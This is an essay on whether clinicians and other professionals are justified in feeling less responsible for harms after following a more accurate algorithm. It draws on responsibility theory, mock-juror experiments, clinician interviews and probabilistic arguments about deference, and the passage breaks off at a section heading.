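# Whether Professionals Are Justified in Feeling Less Responsible for Following a Reliable Algorithm

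## What is meant by feeling less responsible?

Doctors, judges, social workers and loan officers often decide cases with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm takes in data about the case, such as a scan or a criminal record, and returns a reading, a risk score or a proposed course of action. The professional can follow this recommendation or override it, which means acting against it after seeing it. When things go badly, professionals who followed the recommendation often feel less responsible for the outcome than those who overrode it. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether this difference is justified, and the disagreement is hardest to settle when the algorithm is more reliable than the person using it. In an April 2026 workshop report, the UK's Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of the health professions, raised the practical questions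 of how far a professional should "rely on, question, or entirely ignore" an AI recommendation, and who is responsible if a bad one leads to harm.

Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram, forms a view, and then sees the reading of an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes on such images than she does. In the first case, a small patch of tissue looks suspicious to her, but the algorithm rates the scan normal, and she follows it and clears the patient. The patch is cancer, and the patient finds out a year later, when it is harder to treat. In the second case, the patch looks harmless to her, but the algorithm flags it, and she overrides the flag and clears the patient. The patch is again cancer, and the patient again finds out a year later.

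She does the same thing in both cases, and the harm is the same. But overriding the algorithm is likely to feel more like her own doing, because she had a warning and trusted her own judgment over it. If she followed the algorithm, she can truthfully say that the better reader of the two missed the cancer.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nearly all of whom regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor. Seven, including five of those eleven, worried that AI support would make doctors feel less responsible or hand decisions over to the machine. Experiments point in a similar direction. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) found that people took less responsibility for a wrong choice when a machine rather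 than a human expert had suggested it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants felt less responsible when they had only one action to choose from.

Professional rules may add to the asymmetry. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) asks doctors to note in the patient's record when AI has influenced a decision. They should also record their reasoning if they do not follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for care. So a radiologist who overrides the tool in such a case should give her reasons under her own name, while one who follows it usually only needs to record that she used it.

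### Five things "responsible" can mean

The disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of the word. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent) distinguishes six, and traces several common disputes about responsibility to confusion among them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to harms that involve AI. Five senses matter for the radiologist.

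She may have *caused* the harm. Porter and colleagues count someone as a cause if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. Clearing the scan passes that test in both versions. The test also has no degrees, since a person need only be a cause, not the main one. So if feeling less responsible after following the algorithm amounts to thinking "I didn't really do this", that thought is false.

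She also has *role responsibility*, the duties that come with her position. She must read images carefully, know what her tools are for, and put the patient's interests first. She keeps these duties whatever the algorithm recommends. But an employer can set duties unfairly. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, a duty should be clear, achievable with the support the person has, and compatible with her other duties. Their example of an unrealistic duty is requiring the driver of an autonomous vehicle to take over instantly. A hospital that expected a radiologist to recheck every algorithmic reading in a few seconds would be making the same mistake.

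*Answerability* means having to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, whether or not one is at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives the example of a man who tells his neighbour that he drove into her parked car. She should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. Explaining that he swerved to miss a child, or that the steering failed without warning, could clear him of blame, but he would still be accepting that he did the damage and has to answer for it. If he said instead that someone else was driving, or that he had blacked out at the wheel, he would be denying responsibility altogether.

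The radiologist could say "the algorithm said so" either to deny responsibility or to explain her decision. It fails as a denial because she made the decision, and it is incomplete as an explanation because the patient can still ask why she trusted the algorithm over her own suspicion. The German trainees would not accept a chatbot's answer as a justification. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker, and the physicians agreed that they remained accountable even though they did not fully control how the systems work.

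*Blameworthiness* is deserving blame for an act because of a fault in the act or in what led to it. This is the kind of responsibility that following a reliable algorithm is most likely to reduce. If following the algorithm was the careful thing to do, the radiologist may have a good excuse, which is a fact that removes or lessens blame for a harmful act without making the result good. She would still be a cause of the harm, have her duties, and owe the patient an explanation.

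The last sense is *legal liability*. A person can be legally liable without being blameworthy, and vice versa, as Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. According to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), current US malpractice law holds physicians responsible both for following harmful AI recommendations and for ignoring helpful ones, so she could be sued in either version of the case. Porter and colleagues warn that clinicians can become "liability sinks", because the person nearest the harm is often the easiest to sue and may bear all the liability for the system's error. The extent of her legal liability is therefore a poor guide to how guilty she should feel.

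### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing and what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he never read a conspicuous sign above the button warning that it started the treadmill, he is at fault for not knowing. Most philosophers think such culpable ignorance does not excuse a person, at least not completely.

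The radiologist had control in the ordinary sense, because nobody forced her to clear the patient. She did not know that the patch was cancer. But unlike John, she knew that the reading she acted on might be wrong and what harm a missed cancer could do, so she can't claim she was unaware of the risk. If she followed the algorithm, she can say that she took the smaller of two known risks.

Habli and colleagues argue that a clinician who makes the final choice meets both conditions for that choice, but she doesn't directly control how the algorithm reaches its recommendation and often can't find out. Their example is AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly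 overloaded with it. A doctor who gave the fluid anyway could hardly excuse herself by saying the system was opaque, since she could see the problem. That excuse is stronger when nothing she can see contradicts the recommendation. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for the system's decisions.

That conclusion concerns the system's decisions, however, and the radiologist herself decided to clear the patient in both versions. She had the same control and much the same knowledge each time, so those two conditions don't by themselves explain why overriding should feel worse. A further requirement from Porter and colleagues might explain it. They hold that a person deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Following the more accurate reader could meet that standard,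 while overriding it on a hunch would not.

### When a feeling fits

According to Clarke and Rawling's *Reason to Feel Guilty*, a person who feels guilty at least implicitly takes herself to be blameworthy for something, so guilt can be mistaken. Whether the feeling fits depends on whether she is blameworthy, not on whether it does any good. They compare guilt to fear, which a dangerous animal gives a person reason to feel even if the fear will only make it more likely to attack. Guilt can likewise be fitting and still get in the way of things a person has to do. It also comes in degrees, so a doctor can be right to feel some guilt but wrong to feel as much as she does.

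If feeling more responsible makes doctors more accurate, hospitals have a reason to encourage the feeling, even though it would not make any doctor more at fault than before. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases. They saw an AI diagnosis after making their own and could revise when the two disagreed. Physicians who were reminded about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI were right 72% of the time, compared with 59% in a control group. Assigning physicians full responsibility made almost no difference (60%). Accuracy was 50% when responsibility was split equally with the AI, though that drop could be chance. This evidence is modest, because each group had 24 physicians and the cases were adapted from exam questions. Liu and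 Wu also did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

People can also feel guilty about harm that was not their fault. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* recalls the well-known example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and who is admirable for feeling guilt even though guilt does not fit. His case is close to what philosophers call agent-regret, the distress of having caused a harm even without doing wrong.

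Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that they must answer for an outcome. It includes more than guilt, and its parts are justified under different conditions. A radiologist's sense that she must answer to the patient is justified whenever she is answerable, while guilt is justified only if she was at fault. After following the algorithm, she could therefore be right to feel less guilty but wrong to feel that someone else should answer the patient's questions. Feeling "less" responsible also implies a comparison. If someone who follows the algorithm feels less responsible than someone who overrides it, the first may be feeling too little responsibility, the second may be feeling too much, or one of them may really have been more at fault.

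### The two positions

One side holds that reasonable reliance on an algorithm lessens blame. A radiologist owes her patients the most accurate reading she can get. If the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than she does, following it will usually serve them better than relying on her own judgment, and a missed cancer is not evidence that she was careless. Blaming her for it would mean blaming her for bad luck, and would push her colleagues to trust their own judgment in cases where the algorithm does better. On this view, feeling less responsible after following a more accurate algorithm can be justified, and so can feeling more responsible after overriding it without good grounds.

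The other side holds that professionals stay fully responsible for every decision. The patient trusted a doctor, and an algorithm can't owe anyone care or make amends. A doctor who defers, letting another source's judgment replace her own, is still responsible because she decided to defer. Regulators lean this way. The Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors that they remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. The General Medical Council gives UK doctors a similar message in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, but expects those who create, test and update a system to remain responsible for that work. It is less clear how these responsibilities combine. A doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, who signs the treatment orders, wanted to know how much of the blame for wrong advice falls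 on the developers.

Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate the senses of "responsible." A person who says "fully responsible" may mean fully answerable, and a defender of reasonable reliance can accept that. The two sides really disagree about blame, and small changes to the first version of the case show what that disagreement depends on.

Suppose the patient had mentioned a lump, but the algorithm was given only the image. Following the algorithm may then not have been reasonable, however good it is on average. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, in which a user weighs the algorithm's output together with whatever else she knows.

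Or suppose she accepted the algorithm's reading without looking at the patch again. She may then have failed in a duty to verify, meaning a duty to check a recommendation, or the system that made it, before acting on it. Similarly, the failed steering clears Duff's driver only if he had looked after the car. How much checking she owed is harder to say. Under the New Zealand guidance, doctors should check AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable". Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma: a clinician who works out every answer herself gains little from the algorithm, but if she works out none, she accepts its advice blindly.

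Finally, suppose that nobody had tested the algorithm on breast tissue as dense as this patient's. Its track record is then what matters, meaning the evidence of how often it has been right, on which cases and under what conditions. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than the radiologist, its accuracy does little to excuse her if she has no grounds to think so.

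## Do people feel and assign less responsibility when an algorithm is followed?

When a decision turns out badly, people usually blame a professional less for following an algorithm than for overriding one. But they don't consistently blame professionals who followed an algorithm less than those who worked alone or took a human colleague's advice. Most of this evidence is about how much outsiders blame professionals, not how responsible professionals feel.

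### Mock jurors and the cost of overriding

Researchers often study blame with mock jurors, members of the public who read about an invented lawsuit and decide it as a jury would. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one such study, led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the abnormality was in the patient's chest, treatment came late and the patient died. Bernstein's team randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

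In the brain-bleed case, a little over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff, who was suing the radiologist, when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not. Agreeing with the AI therefore reduced the share siding against the radiologist by about six percentage points, while disagreeing with it increased that share by more than fifteen. Most of the gap between the two AI versions comes from extra blame for contradicting the AI.

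The 50% figure is also weaker evidence about following an AI than it may seem, because a radiologist can agree with an AI's miss without following it. If she sees no bleed and the AI finds none either, she would have cleared the patient without it. The radiologist in the first mammogram case, by contrast, cleared the patient against her own suspicion. Bernstein's results don't show whether jurors would be harsher on her, since she had noticed the warning sign, or more lenient, since she had deferred to the better reader.

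When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff fell from half to a third once they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" readings that are wrong. In *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview in AJMC, a US journal of managed care, Bernstein adds that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. Bernstein's tentative explanation is that people otherwise think of AI as almost magically accurate.

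This explanation works well for the radiologist who disagreed with the AI, since overriding it looks more sensible once jurors know it is fallible. It's less clear why knowing this would help the radiologist who agreed. Perhaps jurors concluded that even a good system misses some bleeds, and that this one was hard to see. If jurors punish overriding because they overrate the AI, part of their blame rests on a factual mistake. Their blame would be better founded if the AI were as accurate as they assumed and the radiologist knew it.

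Bernstein and a partly overlapping team then varied how the radiologist worked. As Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports, they gave 282 participants one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overrode it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants given the single-reading version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version.

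The mistake, the harm and the AI's warning were identical in both versions, so jurors must have been responding to the extra care. We can't tell which part of it impressed them, because the radiologist in the second version both looked an extra time and took the first look without the AI's influence. Still, the drop is large enough to bring the figure down to roughly what Bernstein's earlier participants gave a radiologist who had no AI, although comparing different groups of people is risky. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows yet whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

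Bernstein points out that each practice has to weigh the time a second reading takes against the legal protection. Grayson Baird, a co-author, worries more that radiologists will be reluctant to disagree with the AI if they expect a wrong override to count against them, and that patients will have more follow-up scans and tests as a result.

### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

An earlier experiment looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system with all the relevant regulatory approvals recommended either the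 standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed or overrode the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The average ratings were as follows.

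| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the standard dose, following the AI | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose, overriding the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, following the AI | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, overriding the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

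In the 2020 data, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points more favorably when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's recommendation than to ordinary medical practice, and they gave the lowest ratings to a doctor who went against both.

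By 2023 the AI's backing added 0.42 points among US adults, about a third of the earlier effect. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern held, but the size of the effect matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. The two teams used different survey panels, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes. Among German adults the AI's backing added only 0.30 points when the doctor gave the standard dose and almost nothing when the doctor gave a nonstandard one.

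Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were consistently more lenient than the public. They rated following a standard recommendation at 6.03 and overriding it at 5.31, and they thought following a nonstandard recommendation was about as reasonable as following a standard one. At least in this sample, professionals also count an AI's recommendation in favour of a colleague who follows it. Doctors at university hospitals may differ from the experts courts appoint, and everyone in both experiments judged the same cancer case.

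Tobia and colleagues point out that, oddly, participants found it more reasonable to follow bad advice than to override good advice. The AI's advice turned out to be wrong for the patient when the doctor followed it, and right when the doctor overrode it.

This isn't irrational if the doctor couldn't have known which advice was which, but it may also reflect hindsight. A radiologist who wrongly overrides a flag harms the patient and may end up in court, whereas a correct override gives the patient no reason to sue. Jurors, real or mock, therefore see almost only overrides in which the algorithm was right, and they know it was right, which the radiologist didn't know when she decided. To judge whether she deserves more blame than a colleague who followed the algorithm, we would need to know what she could reasonably have thought at the time, including how often overrides like hers are correct.

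### Who seems to have had a choice?

*Don't blame me* is one of the few experiments to measure how responsible decision-makers themselves feel. In it, people felt less responsible when they had only one action to choose from. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, and each time they had up to seven seconds to pick an action. Some could choose from all six actions, while for others a simulated AI had blocked all but four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone had at least one bad outcome to judge.

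Participants with one available action also felt they knew less about what was going on and had contributed less to the crash. But those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action could still refuse it, though they rarely did, and refusing could not have saved the drone.

The drone experiment gives only limited support to the idea that following an algorithm makes people feel less responsible. Having two options was enough to prevent this effect, and a radiologist who is free to override the algorithm has two. The result applies to a hospital where overriding is impossible in practice, for instance because nobody has time to look at the scan again. Beretta and colleagues studied something closer to the ordinary case, and found that people took less responsibility after a machine's wrong suggestion than after a human expert's.

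Other research appears to point the opposite way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with between 296 and 602 participants each. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second employee. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first study, they imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 48 points when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In the fourth study, participants judged someone else and gave that person 64 points with an AI partner and 55 with a human one.

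Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, and this perception statistically explained a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. They seem to have reasoned that if the AI could act only within limits set by others, the human must have had the real discretion. Nothing in the story indicated which team member had made the mistake, so the extra responsibility people took on can't have reflected any extra fault.

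These findings are compatible with the mock-juror results because they come from a different comparison. Bernstein and Tobia compared professionals who agreed with or followed an AI with those who went against one. Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who worked with an AI with those who worked with a human, and nobody in their stories followed or overrode anything. A loan officer could get less blame for following an AI than for overriding it, but still more than for following a colleague.

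In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) made both comparisons in one experiment. People chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to charity. Some had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either GPT-4 or a person. A representative sample of 633 US adults then judged the choices. They could give up some of their own money to take three times as much from a decision-maker, and they divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser.

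On average, participants spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less (4.34) if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and more (6.12) if the person had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment was practically the same whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a human.

When someone followed a person's selfish advice, participants assigned 38% of the responsibility to the adviser, compared with 36% when the adviser was GPT-4. People who followed the AI were therefore held slightly more responsible, much as in the bank studies. But when someone acted selfishly against a person's advice, the adviser's share was only 16%. The difference between following and rejecting a person's advice was thus about 22 points, much larger than the two-point difference between human and AI advisers. Leib and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory, and asking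 people to split a fixed total may itself encourage them to think of blame as something an adviser can take over.

Most of these results would be explained if people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have made a real choice. The drone overseers who had only one available action had no such choice. An AI partner doesn't seem to have one either, so people assign its share of the responsibility to the human. Someone who goes against advice has visibly decided for herself, while someone who follows it seems partly to be carrying out another's decision.

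If that drives the judgments, they are an unreliable guide to who deserves blame. Following the algorithm may look less like a choice than overriding it, but the radiologist in the mammogram cases had the same control either way. Participants in Leib and colleagues' experiment also reduced the punishment even though the advice could not make a selfish choice more reasonable. The decision-makers already knew exactly what each option would pay them and the charity, and the adviser had no better information.

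Experiments like these can show which facts people treat as excuses, but not whether they're right to. Some of those facts do seem relevant to blame. A radiologist who read the scan twice took more care, and an overseer with no alternative had less control. Merely having had an adviser is a much weaker excuse, unless there was good reason to think the adviser knew better. Public leniency therefore isn't enough to defend reasonable reliance, since people may be lenient for reasons that have nothing to do with reliability.

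### Blame that lands on the machine

People sometimes blame the AI itself. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an outcome to which both a human user and an AI had contributed. They rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome (68 on average, against 38 for the human) and thought the outcome would have been less likely without the AI than without the human. This may be because the AI's contribution came closer in time to the outcome, or because the AI had broken a moral norm while the human had done something innocuous. Neither explanation gives a radiologist much reason to expect less blame, because she acts after the algorithm and signs the report herself.

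Blaming the machine also doesn't settle who has to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked each of 199 US mock jurors to judge two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, one of them about a weight-loss plan. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

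Jurors often moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the user or even the victim. If they had regarded the AI as only the company's product, that share should have gone to the company. Depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted, the user or victim received some of it in 27% to 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation is in roughly the user's position. People may be willing to blame the algorithm, but blame her instead when told that it can't be at fault.

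### What clinicians say

Clinicians tend to say that they remain responsible, as most of the German trainees did, but they have different reasons for wanting this. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium about imaginary systems that advised on prescriptions, scans and complex cases. Many wanted the physician to keep "final responsibility". Some simply wanted to stay in control. Others wanted to understand what was going on, and were prepared to follow a system that explained its advice well enough. Others thought that a system that made the decision would ignore their professional autonomy. One physician objected to a computer blocking an order ("I always want to do what I want"), despite thinking that a system with all the necessary information would often be more reliable than a human.

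A person who insists on making a decision herself will find it harder to disown if it goes wrong, though wanting control doesn't make her blameworthy. The wish to understand the advice is more relevant to blame, because a doctor who can see why a system recommends something is more likely to notice when it's mistaken. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues found that the physicians rarely gave explicitly ethical arguments and mostly reasoned from the assumption that certain tasks belonged to doctors.

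Experience also affects how clinicians use the advice. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. (Melanographers are technicians who photograph skin for signs of cancer.) Experienced clinicians typically made their own decision first and then used AI to reassure themselves. One dermatologist reported never relying on AI alone. In the few cases where they couldn't decide, experienced clinicians treated the AI as a genuine second opinion. Clinicians who decide first aren't following the AI when it agrees with them, and the same was true of Bernstein's radiologist.

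Inexperienced clinicians might use AI differently, as an "expert guide" that they consult before making up their minds. The interviewees thought beginners might gain the most from such a guide, but might also come to depend on it, fail to develop their own skills, and not recognise its errors.

Some doctors expect trouble whether they follow an algorithm or depart from it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one participant said that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Physicians in the same study also feared the legal risk of departing from the AI's recommendation, for example after talking to a patient whom a tool had flagged as a suicide risk. The mock-juror experiments suggest that the fear of departing from the recommendation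 is the more realistic of the two, at least with juries.

Doctors and patients may also want different things. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a Belgian radiologist complained that the software wasn't worth the money if doctors still had to supervise everything and take responsibility. The radiologist would have preferred the developers to be responsible. The 16 patients were more forgiving of a doctor's mistakes than of an AI's, so they might accept "I followed the algorithm" less readily than "I got it wrong". They wanted someone who could explain what had happened, which suggests their preference is more about answerability than fault.

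## When is following a more accurate algorithm the better choice?

An algorithm's accuracy might show that following it is the right thing to do, but mock jurors' leniency can't. The argument from accuracy has four steps in the radiologist's case.

1. When a question has a right answer, she should act on the answer that is most likely to be right.
2. The algorithm is right about scans like this one more often than she is.
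3. She knows nothing that makes this scan an exception.
4. So when they disagree, she should follow the algorithm.

The second step depends on the algorithm's track record. Many of the serious objections are to the first and third steps, even though those look harmless. The argument is also only about which choice is better, so a further argument is needed to show that a good choice removes blame for the harm that follows.

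### How often is each of them right when they disagree?

Suppose the algorithm is right about 95% of scans and the radiologist about 85%. A hospital could only estimate these figures, but we can treat them as known for now. Each has to say whether the scan shows cancer, so when they disagree, exactly one is right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the algorithm errs as often on the scans she misreads as on the others. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases, first with independent errors and then with more shared errors.

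| | Independent errors | More shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 8,075 | 8,275 |
| Only the algorithm right | 1,425 | 1,225 |
| Only the radiologist right | 425 | 225 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 275 |

If their errors are independent, the radiologist and the algorithm disagree in 1,850 cases. The algorithm is right in 1,425 of these (77%) and the radiologist in 425 (23%). She would make 1,500 mistakes if she relied on her own judgment and 500 if she always followed the algorithm.

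When she and the algorithm disagree, it has a 77% chance of being right, down from its usual 95%, because a competent reader's disagreement is some evidence that it has made a mistake. It is still more than three times as likely to be right as she is.

If she could pick out the 425 cases in which only she is right, she would cut the mistakes from 500 to 75. Let *r* be her chance of being right about a particular kind of scan, and *a* the algorithm's chance. The probability that she is right and the algorithm wrong is *r*(1 − *a*), and the probability of the reverse is *a*(1 − *r*). The first is larger only when *r* is larger than *a*. So if the algorithm is right 95% of the time, she should override it only where her own chance exceeds 95%. On scans she gets right 90% of the time, which is better than her average, the algorithm is still right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, but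 on scans she gets right 99% of the time, she is right in about five out of six.

The relevant figure is how often she is right about such scans, which may differ from how sure she feels. Suppose she feels 99% sure about 1,000 scans but is right about only 900. If she trusts herself on all of them, she makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as the algorithm would. A scan that is easy for her may also be easy for the algorithm. If the algorithm gets 99.5% of the easy scans right, following it is still the better choice even if she gets 99% of them right.

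The doctor's and the algorithm's errors are also unlikely to be independent in practice, since a faint tumour is hard for both to see. In the last column of the table, both are wrong in 2.75% of cases instead of 0.75%, although each is as accurate as before. They now disagree in only 1,450 cases, and the algorithm is right in 1,225 of them, or about 84%. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the algorithm when the two disagree. But they leave 275 mistakes, instead of 75, in cases where the two agree, so nothing prompts a second look. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, warn that such "false confirmation" can strengthen a doctor's mistaken belief that she is making the right decision.

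### Calibration, accuracy and rare diseases

An algorithm can be well calibrated, meaning that events occur about as often as its stated probabilities imply, without being much help with a particular patient. If 1 in 100 women at a screening clinic has cancer, a tool that gave every scan a 1% risk would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish the women who have cancer from those who don't.

A source can also be very useful even if it is badly calibrated. The discussion under *Local Trust*, a blog post about deference, describes a hypothetical forecaster who only ever gives a 60% or 40% chance of rain. You are certain that it will rain if she says 60% and that it won't if she says 40%. You think she is far too cautious, but you would still plan your day around her forecasts.

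The share of right answers can also mislead. At the screening clinic, a reader who called every scan normal would miss every cancer but still be right 99% of the time, more often than either the radiologist or the algorithm.

It therefore matters which of the two suspects cancer. Suppose the algorithm gives the right answer for 95% of the women who have cancer and 95% of those who don't, while the radiologist manages 85% for each group, again with independent errors. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the two still disagree in 1,850 cases:

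- In 1,415 cases only the radiologist suspects cancer, and about 4 of these women have it (0.3%).
- In 435 cases only the algorithm flags cancer, and about 14 of these women have it (3%).

In one mammogram case, the radiologist follows the algorithm and clears a patient she had doubts about, and the patient's risk is about 0.3%. In the other, she overrides a flag and clears the patient, and the risk is about 3%, roughly eleven times as high. This difference in risk gives us a better reason to think worse of the override than the impression that she made more of a choice does.

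However, 97% of these flags are false alarms. If the radiologist asked only whose answer was more likely to be right, she would override all of them. That would be a bad policy, because missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test, and a 3% risk may well be enough to justify one. So the first step of the argument needs correcting. She should start from the best available probabilities and then consider how bad each mistake would be.

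### What does deferring involve?

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a weather forecaster to explain what it means to rely on someone else's probabilities. If you treat her as an expert on the weather, your probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%. This involves trusting both her information and her judgment, meaning how she draws conclusions from that information. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she was crazy instead of sharing her confidence.

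Usually we defer only partly to an adviser, and then it matters who is more likely to be right when we disagree. Elga argues that you should judge this independently of your own reasoning about the disputed point. If you think an adviser is more than 50% likely to be right in a disagreement, you count the adviser as your superior on that question. By this standard the algorithm is the radiologist's superior, since it is right in 77% of their disagreements. When they disagree, she should still think the algorithm is 77% likely to be right, even after she has studied the scan and found her own reading convincing.

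Elga's reason is that otherwise people could conclude that they were better judges than others without any evidence. Two friends might judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them assumed she was probably right whenever they disagreed, she would end up sure that she was the better judge, based only on her own opinions. A radiologist who counted each disagreement as a mistake by the algorithm, without finding out what the patient had, would be reasoning in the same way.

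Whether to follow the more accurate algorithm can still depend on the circumstances of the disagreement. When two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably be confident that the second is wrong, because answers that seem absurd to her usually are. Similarly, the radiologist could disregard an algorithm that rated a large, obvious tumour as normal, as long as her sense of what is obvious has been reliable.

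In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you defer to an expert if you would prefer to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. Deference can be limited to certain questions. You might defer to a forecaster on decisions about tomorrow's weather, but not on whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

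This definition explains why the two useless sources at the screening clinic don't deserve deference. Anyone who can tell scans apart even slightly would do better with her own probabilities than with a tool that gives every patient a 1% risk. Nobody who was worried about missing a cancer would let the reader who calls every scan normal decide for her. The definition also separates facts from goals, because the expert supplies the probabilities while the person who defers still decides how good or bad each outcome would be.

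You can defer to someone in this sense and still adjust their forecast. In the main example in *Local Trust*, you would put the chance of rain at 40% before hearing a forecast. When a forecaster called Alice says 75%, you raise your estimate only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather have her decide for you than decide without her forecast, but you do best by combining her forecast with what you know about her.

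### Should the algorithm's view replace her own?

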